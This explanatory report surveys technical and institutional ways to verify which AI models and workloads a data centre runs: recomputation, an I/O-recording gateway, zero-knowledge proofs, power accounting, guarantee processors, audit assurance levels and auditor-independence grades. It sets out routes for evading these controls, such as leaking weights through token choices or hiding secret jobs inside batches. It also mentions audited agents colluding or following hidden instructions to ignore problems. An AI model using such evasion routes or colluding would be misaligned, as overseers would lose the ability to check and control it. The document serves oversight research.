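Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 each time. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests it is handling.

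A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens a model chooses, and the rest of the answer then diverges. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different answers. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even a correct computation may fail an exact comparison.

One response is to tolerate small differences but leave the operator as little freedom as possible. In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the operator and verifier use the same random seed. For each possible next token, the software calculates:

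total = model's score + temperature × random number

It then picks the token with the highest total. The temperature is a setting that controls how varied the answers are. With the same seed, the verifier and the operator get the same random numbers, so their totals should differ only by rounding. If the verifier's best token has a total of 5.02 and the operator returned one with a total of 5.01, rounding is a plausible explanation. Something else is probably wrong if the returned token has a total of 3.

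In the tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. Small changes were harder to detect when honest operators used different GPUs. For one model that ran on both A100s and H200s, a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to separate from normal variation.

Other methods compare samples of the model's internal values. They need fewer tokens, but they only show that the model could have processed the text. An operator could produce the answer some other way, run it through the approved model afterwards, and submit the resulting values.

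A second approach reproduces the rounding exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that a verifier can exactly reproduce the results of standard software on Nvidia GPUs if it knows the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of the model across GPUs and batch size. Normally only the batch size changes, so the operator has to record only one extra number each time the model runs. The exceptions were a few programs for compressed models, in which the order of additions depends on chance.

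The verifier doesn't need the same GPU either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicts the results of four Nvidia GPU models bit for bit. Most tests covered individual parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, though one covered a full pass through it. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes Hawkeye as another method that exactly reproduces Nvidia's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor.

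Exact results can also expose some undeclared work, because adding a secret request to a declared batch changes the batch size and often the rounding of the declared answers. In Cankaya's experiments, however, the batch size made no difference to the results when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. When it was writing, some neighbouring batch sizes gave the same results, but this became rarer as the text grew longer. A secret request is therefore easier to hide while the model reads a long prompt than while it writes a long answer. Secret work on a separate GPU does not affect the declared results, so this test cannot detect it.

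Developers can also write software that always adds numbers in the same order. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for one such set of programs, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek claims very little loss for its V4 model. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPUs, but only for the model's linear layers, which multiply their inputs by the weights.

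### Recomputing parts of a training run

Repeating a whole training run would double its cost, so verifiers have to check pieces of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a company to train its secret model further on their data. AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps. The company saves the values at the edges of each block and sends hashes of them to the customer. Later the customer picks some blocks, and an enclave on an ordinary processor recomputes them without revealing the weights.

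Attested groups of GPUs are still far too small for the largest training runs, but the GPUs that do the training do not need enclave support. A block only has to fit into the memory of the checking machine.

On language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the recording made training take 11 to 36% longer. It needed 131 to 304 GB of storage for every 2,048 training examples, and checking one block took between 21 seconds and two minutes. One measurement for the larger model was 179 GB per 2,048 examples, and at that rate a million examples would need about 87 TB.

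The chance of detection depends on how widespread the cheating is. If the company skipped a quarter of the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks would reveal it 87% of the time. If it altered a tenth of the parameters at a single step, the customer would have to check half of all blocks for a 50% chance of detecting it.

AFTUNE accepts small rounding differences, which makes it less reliable for checking the trained model's answers. With the 16-bit numbers common in AI, ordinary rounding differences were about as large as some malicious changes that could alter an answer. AFTUNE therefore recommends at least 32 bits for those checks, but a service that normally runs at 16 bits would then run slower and use more memory.

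*OPEN-1B* (2026) published its training data, its code and a copy of the model from every 100 training steps. Anyone can repeat any step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same numbers, whether the machine has an Nvidia GPU, an Apple GPU or neither. Making the results reproducible slowed the main matrix operations several times over. Few companies would accept that slowdown for a leading model, let alone publish its data, code and intermediate copies.

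### Recording everything that leaves the cluster

The results of a secret job usually have to leave the data centre before anyone can use them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that records all traffic in and out. The operator would then have to match every outgoing message with a declared job. It would work like this:

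1. Incoming traffic is normally encrypted. The operator decrypts it at the edge of the data centre and sends it through the gateway. Answers take the same route in reverse.
2. Data packets contain technical fields whose values the sender can choose, and an operator could use them to send a hidden message. The gateway overwrites them with random values.
3. The gateway holds each packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the timing cannot carry a message either.
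4. A processor hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier, over a separate optical fibre.
5. The operator stores the contents. If the verifier later selects a hash, the operator must deliver the matching data to a guarded facility, which recomputes the answer.

The design does not need a processor that both sides trust, so American inspectors do not have to trust a Chinese chip, or the reverse. Each processor belongs to one side, and the other side monitors its output through a passive splitter, which sends part of the light in a fibre into a second fibre. This lets the operator confirm that the verifier receives only hashes. For the random values, each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result.

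The researchers estimate that 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, would generate up to 1,260 petabytes (1.26 million TB) of traffic to store each year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate assumes that every token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting, so a more efficient design would need much less storage.

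The model's own answers are the biggest remaining leak. If the verifier tolerates rounding differences, the operator can choose between tokens that both look acceptable and encode a message in the choices. The researchers put this at about 0.1 bit per token. For a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs:

200,000 × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bit = 40 million bits per second

At that speed, an operator who controlled every answer could leak a 1 TB model in under three days. This is a worst case, but it shows why exact recomputation matters. Faked hardware failures could leak about another 1,000 bits a day.

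The gateway also cannot detect activity that stays inside the building. The secret training run on 100 GPUs could continue for all 116 days without sending a packet through the gateway. Afterwards the operator could keep the model in the building and send out only a few conclusions, which would take very little bandwidth. Cankaya and colleagues want to monitor the traffic between the GPUs as well, but leave that to later work.

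Somebody must also make sure that no other connection exists, because a hidden radio, signals on the power line or even temperature changes could carry data around the gateway. Nobody has built the device yet. The researchers' software simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, roughly a ten-thousandth of what the large cluster would need, though they point to existing devices that do similar work at 100 billion bits per second.

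Private AI services such as Apple's create another difficulty because the company cannot read or keep users' requests, so it could not give auditors the data behind a hash. The service would have to keep some sealed record for them, and users might reasonably object to this.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets an operator show that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, without revealing the weights. The operator first commits to the weights, then expresses the calculation as equations and produces a proof that they hold. The verifier can check the proof without rerunning the model or trusting any chip.

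The obstacle is the time needed to produce the proof. Karvonen and colleagues quote one system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. Another, zkLLM, took 803 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, plus time for the commitments. At that rate, the proofs alone for a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

In September, Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, scaled proofs to a model with 70 billion parameters by proving only part of the calculation. They divided the calculation into 163 parts and committed to the values passing between them. Then they proved the first part, the last part and three others chosen at random. The proof took 1,259 seconds to produce and 46 seconds to check. At the same rate, proving all 163 parts would take about 11 hours.

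An audit that checks three random parts out of 161 has a 3 ÷ 161, or 1.9%, chance of catching a single false part. Reaching a 95% chance would take 160 separate audits of the same fault. As in recomputation, the operator must commit to its values before the random choice. Otherwise it can keep changing the false values until the sample avoids them. On a small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

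The proof also applies to a special version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. In tests on a smaller model, this version and the ordinary one had the same most likely next token at about 85% of positions. A valid proof is therefore not evidence that the ordinary version produced the answer a user received. Lim and Yong also don't claim secrecy for their implementation, because its proofs may leak information about the weights. They used test parameters, and whoever generated those parameters might be able to forge proofs. A real service would need a public ceremony to create the parameters, much as chip makers need one for their keys.

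Researchers have also built zero-knowledge proofs of training, but Jin and colleagues point out that for large language models, the computation required limits one such system, VeriLoRA, to a method that trains only a small part of the model. For now, zero-knowledge proofs suit small models and occasional disputes. Recomputation gives weaker evidence, because somebody has to trust the checking machine, but it works with much larger models and takes far less computation. Neither method can detect a job that the operator leaves out.

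### Accounting for power and computing capacity

Inspectors can estimate how much work is missing if they know what a data centre could have computed:

unexplained computation = available capacity − computation needed for the declared work

If the declared work of 10,000 GPUs accounts for 95% of their capacity, the other 5% could perform 10²⁴ operations in 23 days. Inspectors cannot tell from this calculation whether that capacity was used or idle.

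An operator can make the gap look smaller by overstating what its declared jobs needed. For example, it might declare 100 hours for a job that efficient software finishes in 90. Recomputing a sample with the most efficient software available would expose some of this overstatement. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes estimating a job's best possible efficiency and the power it should draw.

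Power meters are cheap and already in place, and Ansari considers them usable now for rough detection. He gives the example of the language model BLOOM, whose training used about 3,600 kWh a day, an average of 150 kW. At 1 kW per GPU, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would draw 10 MW, and a secret job of BLOOM's size would make up 1.5% of that. Ordinary variation in the power used by the declared work could easily hide such a job.

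Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Programs that combine these readings with other data, such as network traffic, have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested these programs against operators who disguise their work. Ansari also found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

Counting operations inside the chip would be more precise. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory use, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and an owner who controls the firmware could interfere with them. One proposal would spread 10,000 small metering circuits across each chip, taking up less than 1% of an H100's area. These circuits don't exist yet, and they could not be added to chips already made. Detailed counters can also leak secrets from enclaves, as Gloria Z notes.

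Another proposed check tests the GPU's memory. The verifier has a GPU run a quick calculation on a random piece of the model it is supposed to hold. If another model has taken up the space, the GPU has to fetch the missing piece and returns the result too late. A small secret model could still fit in the remaining memory.

### Guarded enclosures and visits

A manufacturer could use a second chip, called a *guarantee processor*, to monitor the AI chip instead of relying on the AI chip to monitor itself. Both chips would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure, and everything entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor. The processor could count operations, record the hashes of training data, and erase its keys if someone opened the enclosure. It could use an open design such as OpenTitan. The best-known version of this idea is FlexHEG.

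A single guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of circuits spread across a chip, but breaking it defeats the whole system. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the processor would slow the AI chip. Its designers expect that strong physical security could take several years, and Ansari classes the proposal as requiring research. A processor that controls an AI chip could also switch it off. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, since one government could otherwise use this power to coerce others.

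On-site inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can count the GPUs, trace the cables, look for extra connections and check the seals. Most of the other methods depend on these checks. The network gateway misses traffic that bypasses it through another cable, and the accounting formula is wrong if 500 GPUs are missing from the list. But visits take a lot of labour, and inspectors can't tell what software is running by looking at the hardware. An operator can also stop a secret job before the inspectors arrive and restart it after they leave.

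Finding a secret data centre is a separate problem. Ansari discusses electricity records, infrared images that show waste heat, and a registry that follows every advanced chip from the factory. Fewer than two dozen facilities made such chips in 2023, which makes a registry more practical. Large sites are hard to hide from these methods, but a room with 100 GPUs is much easier. The registry would also not list chips that entered the country before it began.

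### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine many of these methods in a plan for international agreements. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance by itself:

| Layer | Evidence | Needs a trusted AI chip? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | the chip's own records of its work | yes | untrusted suppliers and insecure older chips |
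| Network taps | data exchanged between chips | no | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | total use, compared with recomputed work | no | unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | reports from staff | no | depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | inconsistencies between staff accounts | no | people may lie successfully |
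| National intelligence | spying and intercepted messages | no | other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Five of the six layers work without a trusted AI chip, so a flaw in Nvidia's or Huawei's security would not defeat the whole system. Network taps and sensors need other trusted equipment, including a small analysis cluster that both sides guard. These two layers are also less independent than they appear in the table. Both rely on comparing measurements with declared work, so an operator that learned to fake the comparison could weaken both at once.

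The three layers that rely on people are the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. They based their plan on published research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. Many of the technologies in it don't exist yet.

A secret job on 100 GPUs could cross a threshold of 10²⁴ operations while using far fewer chips than the thousands that the plan is designed to oversee. Staff may also be less likely to report it, because a handful of people could run it. States that want to enforce such a low threshold would therefore need much tighter accounting than states that only want to stop another country from secretly training a leading model.

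For a first agreement, the most practical combination is probably on-site inspection to establish which machines exist, power meters to monitor their use, and recomputation to test what the operator declares. All three can start with existing chips. Enclave attestation would then add evidence about the software and help keep the weights secret during the checks.

| Method | Model identity | Software identity | Completeness | Secrecy | Existing hardware |
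|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave attestation | yes, if the measurement covers the weights | yes | no | yes, unless someone breaks the enclave | only chips with enclave support |
| Recomputation | yes, for sampled work | partly, through exact rounding | no | yes, in an enclave or jointly guarded cluster | yes |
| Network gateway | only with recomputation | no | partly, for data that leave the cluster | yes, the verifier receives only hashes | yes, once somebody builds it |
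| Zero-knowledge proofs | yes, but only partial proofs at 70 billion parameters | no | no | yes in principle | yes |
| Power and compute accounting | no | no | partly, with a wide margin of error | mostly | yes for power meters, no for new counters |
| Guarantee processor | yes, if it works as planned | partly | partly, for chips in enclosures | yes, while the enclosure holds | some versions |
| On-site inspection | no | no | partly, for machines at known sites | depends on what inspectors may see | yes |

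## Deciding which systems to verify and how strictly

Inspections, recomputation and attestation all take money and specialists, so nobody can apply all of them to every AI system. Someone has to decide which systems get the strictest checks, but there is no agreed list of *critical AI systems*, meaning those whose failure, misuse or secret alteration could do severe harm.

### Four levels of assurance

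*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most capable models. At higher levels, outsiders can put more confidence in the auditor's conclusion. The paper's cost estimates are very rough, and its dates for the top two levels assume large investments soon.

| Level | Length | Main evidence | Cost | Ready, as estimated in January 2026 |
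|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | weeks to a few months | tests of one system from outside, and the company's own statements | $300,000–600,000 | now |
| AAL-2 | several months | some access to the system's internals, repeats of the company's tests, internal documents, interviews | $1 million or more | early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | several years | full access to all models, continuous monitoring, accounts of computing use | several million dollars a year | possibly early 2027 |
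| AAL-4 | continuous | hardware attestation, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent teams | several million dollars a year | possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor can find carelessness and cherry-picked test results, but still assumes the company is not actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit should uncover most deception, though not tampering with the monitoring equipment or with chips before delivery. AAL-4 is for cases such as an agreement between the US and China, where one side might cheat with all the resources of a state.

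Hardware attestation first appears at AAL-4, alongside tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering, but it could be useful as early as AAL-2. An AAL-2 auditor has to confirm that customers get the model the auditor tested, and Brundage and colleagues suggest doing this by comparing statistical patterns. If the service already produces attestation reports that cover the weights, the auditor could compare hashes instead.

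Brundage and colleagues call AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. Auditors cannot yet be sure they have seen everything, since an employee could carry a model out of the data centre on a USB stick. Even a complete audit goes out of date as soon as somebody switches off a safety feature. Auditors also often need the information that the company most wants to protect.

Some remedies depend on people, such as auditors who work inside the company or rewards for whistleblowers. Others need new technology, such as a *data diode*, a one-way link that would let a data centre send out a small, agreed amount of information while blocking incoming commands. Enclaves can protect secrets during a test, but the pilot by Anthropic, OpenMined and the UK AI Security Institute used only small models that were not publicly deployed.

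Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 for the most advanced, and otherwise leave the choice open. They suggest weighing the cost of a stricter audit against the harm from a mistaken one. In simple terms, a stricter audit is worth paying for if:

chance of a serious hidden fault × extra chance of finding it × harm avoided > extra cost

Suppose there is a 1% chance of such a fault, and a stricter audit is 20 percentage points more likely to find it. Spending an extra $500,000 on the audit is then worthwhile if the fault could cause more than $250 million of harm. Spending an extra $5 million is worthwhile if it could cause more than $2.5 billion. These probabilities are invented, but the calculation suggests why only a few systems would justify the highest levels.

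### How ready enclave attestation is

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI through its hardware as deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. He considers physical inspection deployable now. He rates attestation of AI workloads in enclaves as requiring research and development, which on his scale means it is plausible but has no working prototype. Remote attestation that builds on today's commercial enclaves is near-term, but a version that could withstand a state with physical access also requires research and development.

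Part of this assessment is out of date, because protection now covers groups of GPUs and researchers have built working prototypes of attested model tests. But nobody has attested a training run across thousands of accelerators, and current chips don't protect against an owner who opens them. The rating is still reasonable for treaties, but too pessimistic for a regulator who wants to know which model a company's public service runs. Ansari himself considers enclave attestation a strong fit for domestic regulation and voluntary use by companies, and a weaker one for agreements between states.

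### Grading the auditor and the evidence separately

An audit can have an independent auditor and still rest on evidence that the audited company could have altered. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, therefore grade the auditor's independence separately from how well the evidence is protected against tampering. Their protocol is for AI agents, which companies now both audit and use as auditors. It also grades how much the auditor's AI has in common with the AI it checks, because two agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

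| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the two AI systems share | What the evidence withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the audited system or its operators | model, tools and hosting | nothing, because it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | another team in the same organisation | some tools, safeguards or hosting | changes by the agent |
| 2 | a separate firm that the audited company pays | at most a cloud provider | later changes by the operator or provider |
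| 3 | a body that a third party appoints and pays | no learned component | also records that the provider invents |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator's auditor uses the audited company's own model and relies on the agent's own account, the audit gets a 0. Enclave attestation is one way to raise the evidence from grade 2 to grade 3.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated what this scheme implies for an agent that checks invoices. In one case, an internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family and relies on the provider's logs. They assume that 90% of the first agent's misses come from weaknesses the two agents share. Of every 100 faults the first agent missed, the second therefore misses 90 and catches almost all of the other 10, or about 9.9. They also assume that the team reports only 60% of what it catches:

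9.9% × 0.6 = 5.9%

This figure covers duplicate invoices and hidden instructions that make the agent ignore a problem. The audit finds no cases of the other two types of fault, an operator rewriting the log and agents secretly coordinating, under the model's assumption that ordinary logs contain no usable trace of them.

| Audit | Faults found, for the hardest type to detect |
|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 0% |
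| External firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | 8.9% |
| Internal team, unrelated AI, attested evidence | 51.6% |
| External firm, unrelated AI, attested evidence | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, unrelated AI, attested evidence | 85.9% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that the study "validates the model, not the world". They chose the inputs instead of measuring them, so their numbers are not the detection rates of real audits. The 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when they vary the two assumptions behind it.

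The model is more useful for showing when attestation matters. Attested evidence does no better than tamper-evident logs on any of the four fault types, because none of them involves a provider that invents records from the start. When Ghanem and Al-Bander add that possibility, every audit without attested evidence drops to 0% for the hardest type. If the main worry is that somebody will alter records later, signed logs with an outside witness may be enough, but attestation is worth its extra cost when the provider itself might lie.

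### What should come first

Gloria Z would start with the privacy products that customers already pay for and add safety rules to the software that these products attest. The software could send every request through a safety filter, log the computation used and check a user's age without learning who they are. An auditor would then examine the software without needing to read anyone's conversations.

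She also explains why this may not be enough for a treaty. A company gains little from making its product withstand attacks by a state, and its staff may neglect tedious work, such as by postponing updates, ignoring key revocations or accepting a signature without properly checking it. She writes that if she were the attacker, she would look for this complacency first.

Ansari would build on what already works, such as cloud companies' records, identity checks on their customers, and inspections. He argues that laws should not rely on technology that still needs research, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility. But he doesn't want to postpone the research, because new chip features take years to spread. The few countries that make advanced chips could lose their power to require such features by about 2032 in his pessimistic scenario, or 2036 in his optimistic one.

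These proposals deal with different cheaters, so they conflict less than they seem to. Commercial attestation can help a regulator catch a company that quietly swaps its model, and customers will pay for much of the software. Those customers have little reason to pay for chips that resist tampering by a hostile state, so governments would probably have to fund them.

### What laws and voluntary pledges ask for

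The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Ansari, the model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. He finds that the EU relies on developers' own figures for how much computation they used and has no independent technical way to check them.

The Act also requires systems it classifies as high-risk to keep automatic logs, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that these logs don't have to be tamper-evident. Depending on the system, either the provider or an outside body checks that it meets the rules. The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but the city defines independence only for the auditor, not for the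 evidence.

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". An evaluator can meet that description without receiving any attestation reports.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with about as much access as an employee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can watch a model's training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff. There are no standards yet for what they may see or how they should report it. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the non-profit METR had begun to receive such access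 and would publish its risk assessments.

OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Money may also limit the evaluators' independence. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and already runs a joint business group with the firm, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme, an evaluator paid by the company could score at most 2 for independence.

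These pledges give people access, while attestation would require servers to prove what they run, and each can make up for a weakness in the other. An evaluator inside the company may hear about a secret internal model that no attestation report covers, but the public has to take the evaluator's word that the model assessed is the one in service. If the service were attested, the evaluator could publish the model's hash and users' apps could check it against the attestation report.

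### Three cases

The right checks depend on who might cheat, what harm could follow, how often the software changes and who controls the site.

| | Frontier model in one company's data centres | Fixed diagnostic model in hospitals | Open-weight model on thousands of private machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who might cheat | the company or an employee | the supplier or an intruder | any owner |
| Possible harm | severe and widespread | the same wrong diagnosis in many hospitals | depends on the model and the owner |
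| Software changes | often | rarely | whenever an owner likes |
| Control of the site | the company | the hospital | each owner |
| Best first check | AAL-2 audit | attestation and clinical testing | audit before release |

For the frontier model, the engineering cost of attestation would be small compared with the cost of running the service. The company could attest the weights, safety filters and system prompt, which matter most for safety, and leave out parts such as the design of the app, so that fewer updates would need new reference values. But an outside auditor would have most reason to suspect the company itself, which owns the building where the chips run. The auditor would therefore need an independent list of the company's chips and regular visits to check it. The auditor should also examine models that only employees use, because attesting the public service would not reveal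 them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a model can do harm without a public release.

Attestation suits the hospital model better than a model covered by a treaty. The risks include a supplier replacing the approved model with a cheaper one, or an intruder changing a setting. The hospital has little reason to open the machine and steal its key, so weak physical protection matters less. If the supplier sells two hardware versions and releases new software once a year, a regulator has to approve only two new reference values each year. The supplier can also spread the engineering cost across all its hospital customers.

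Public hospitals could demand attestation when they buy the system. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits for AI they purchase, especially in health and defence. But a matching hash would not show that the model works for a particular hospital's patients, so doctors would still have to compare its diagnoses with what they later learn about those patients.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. Attestation works well for customers who rent such a model from a hosting company, because anyone can compute the correct hash from the published files. It does nothing about people who run their own copies and choose not to send reports. They can also train the model further. Research Ansari cites found that this typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation. He notes that nobody can recall or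 patch the copies after release. The strictest check therefore has to come before publication, while the developer can still decide not to release the model. Auditors should test the model with its safeguards switched off, since some people will remove them.
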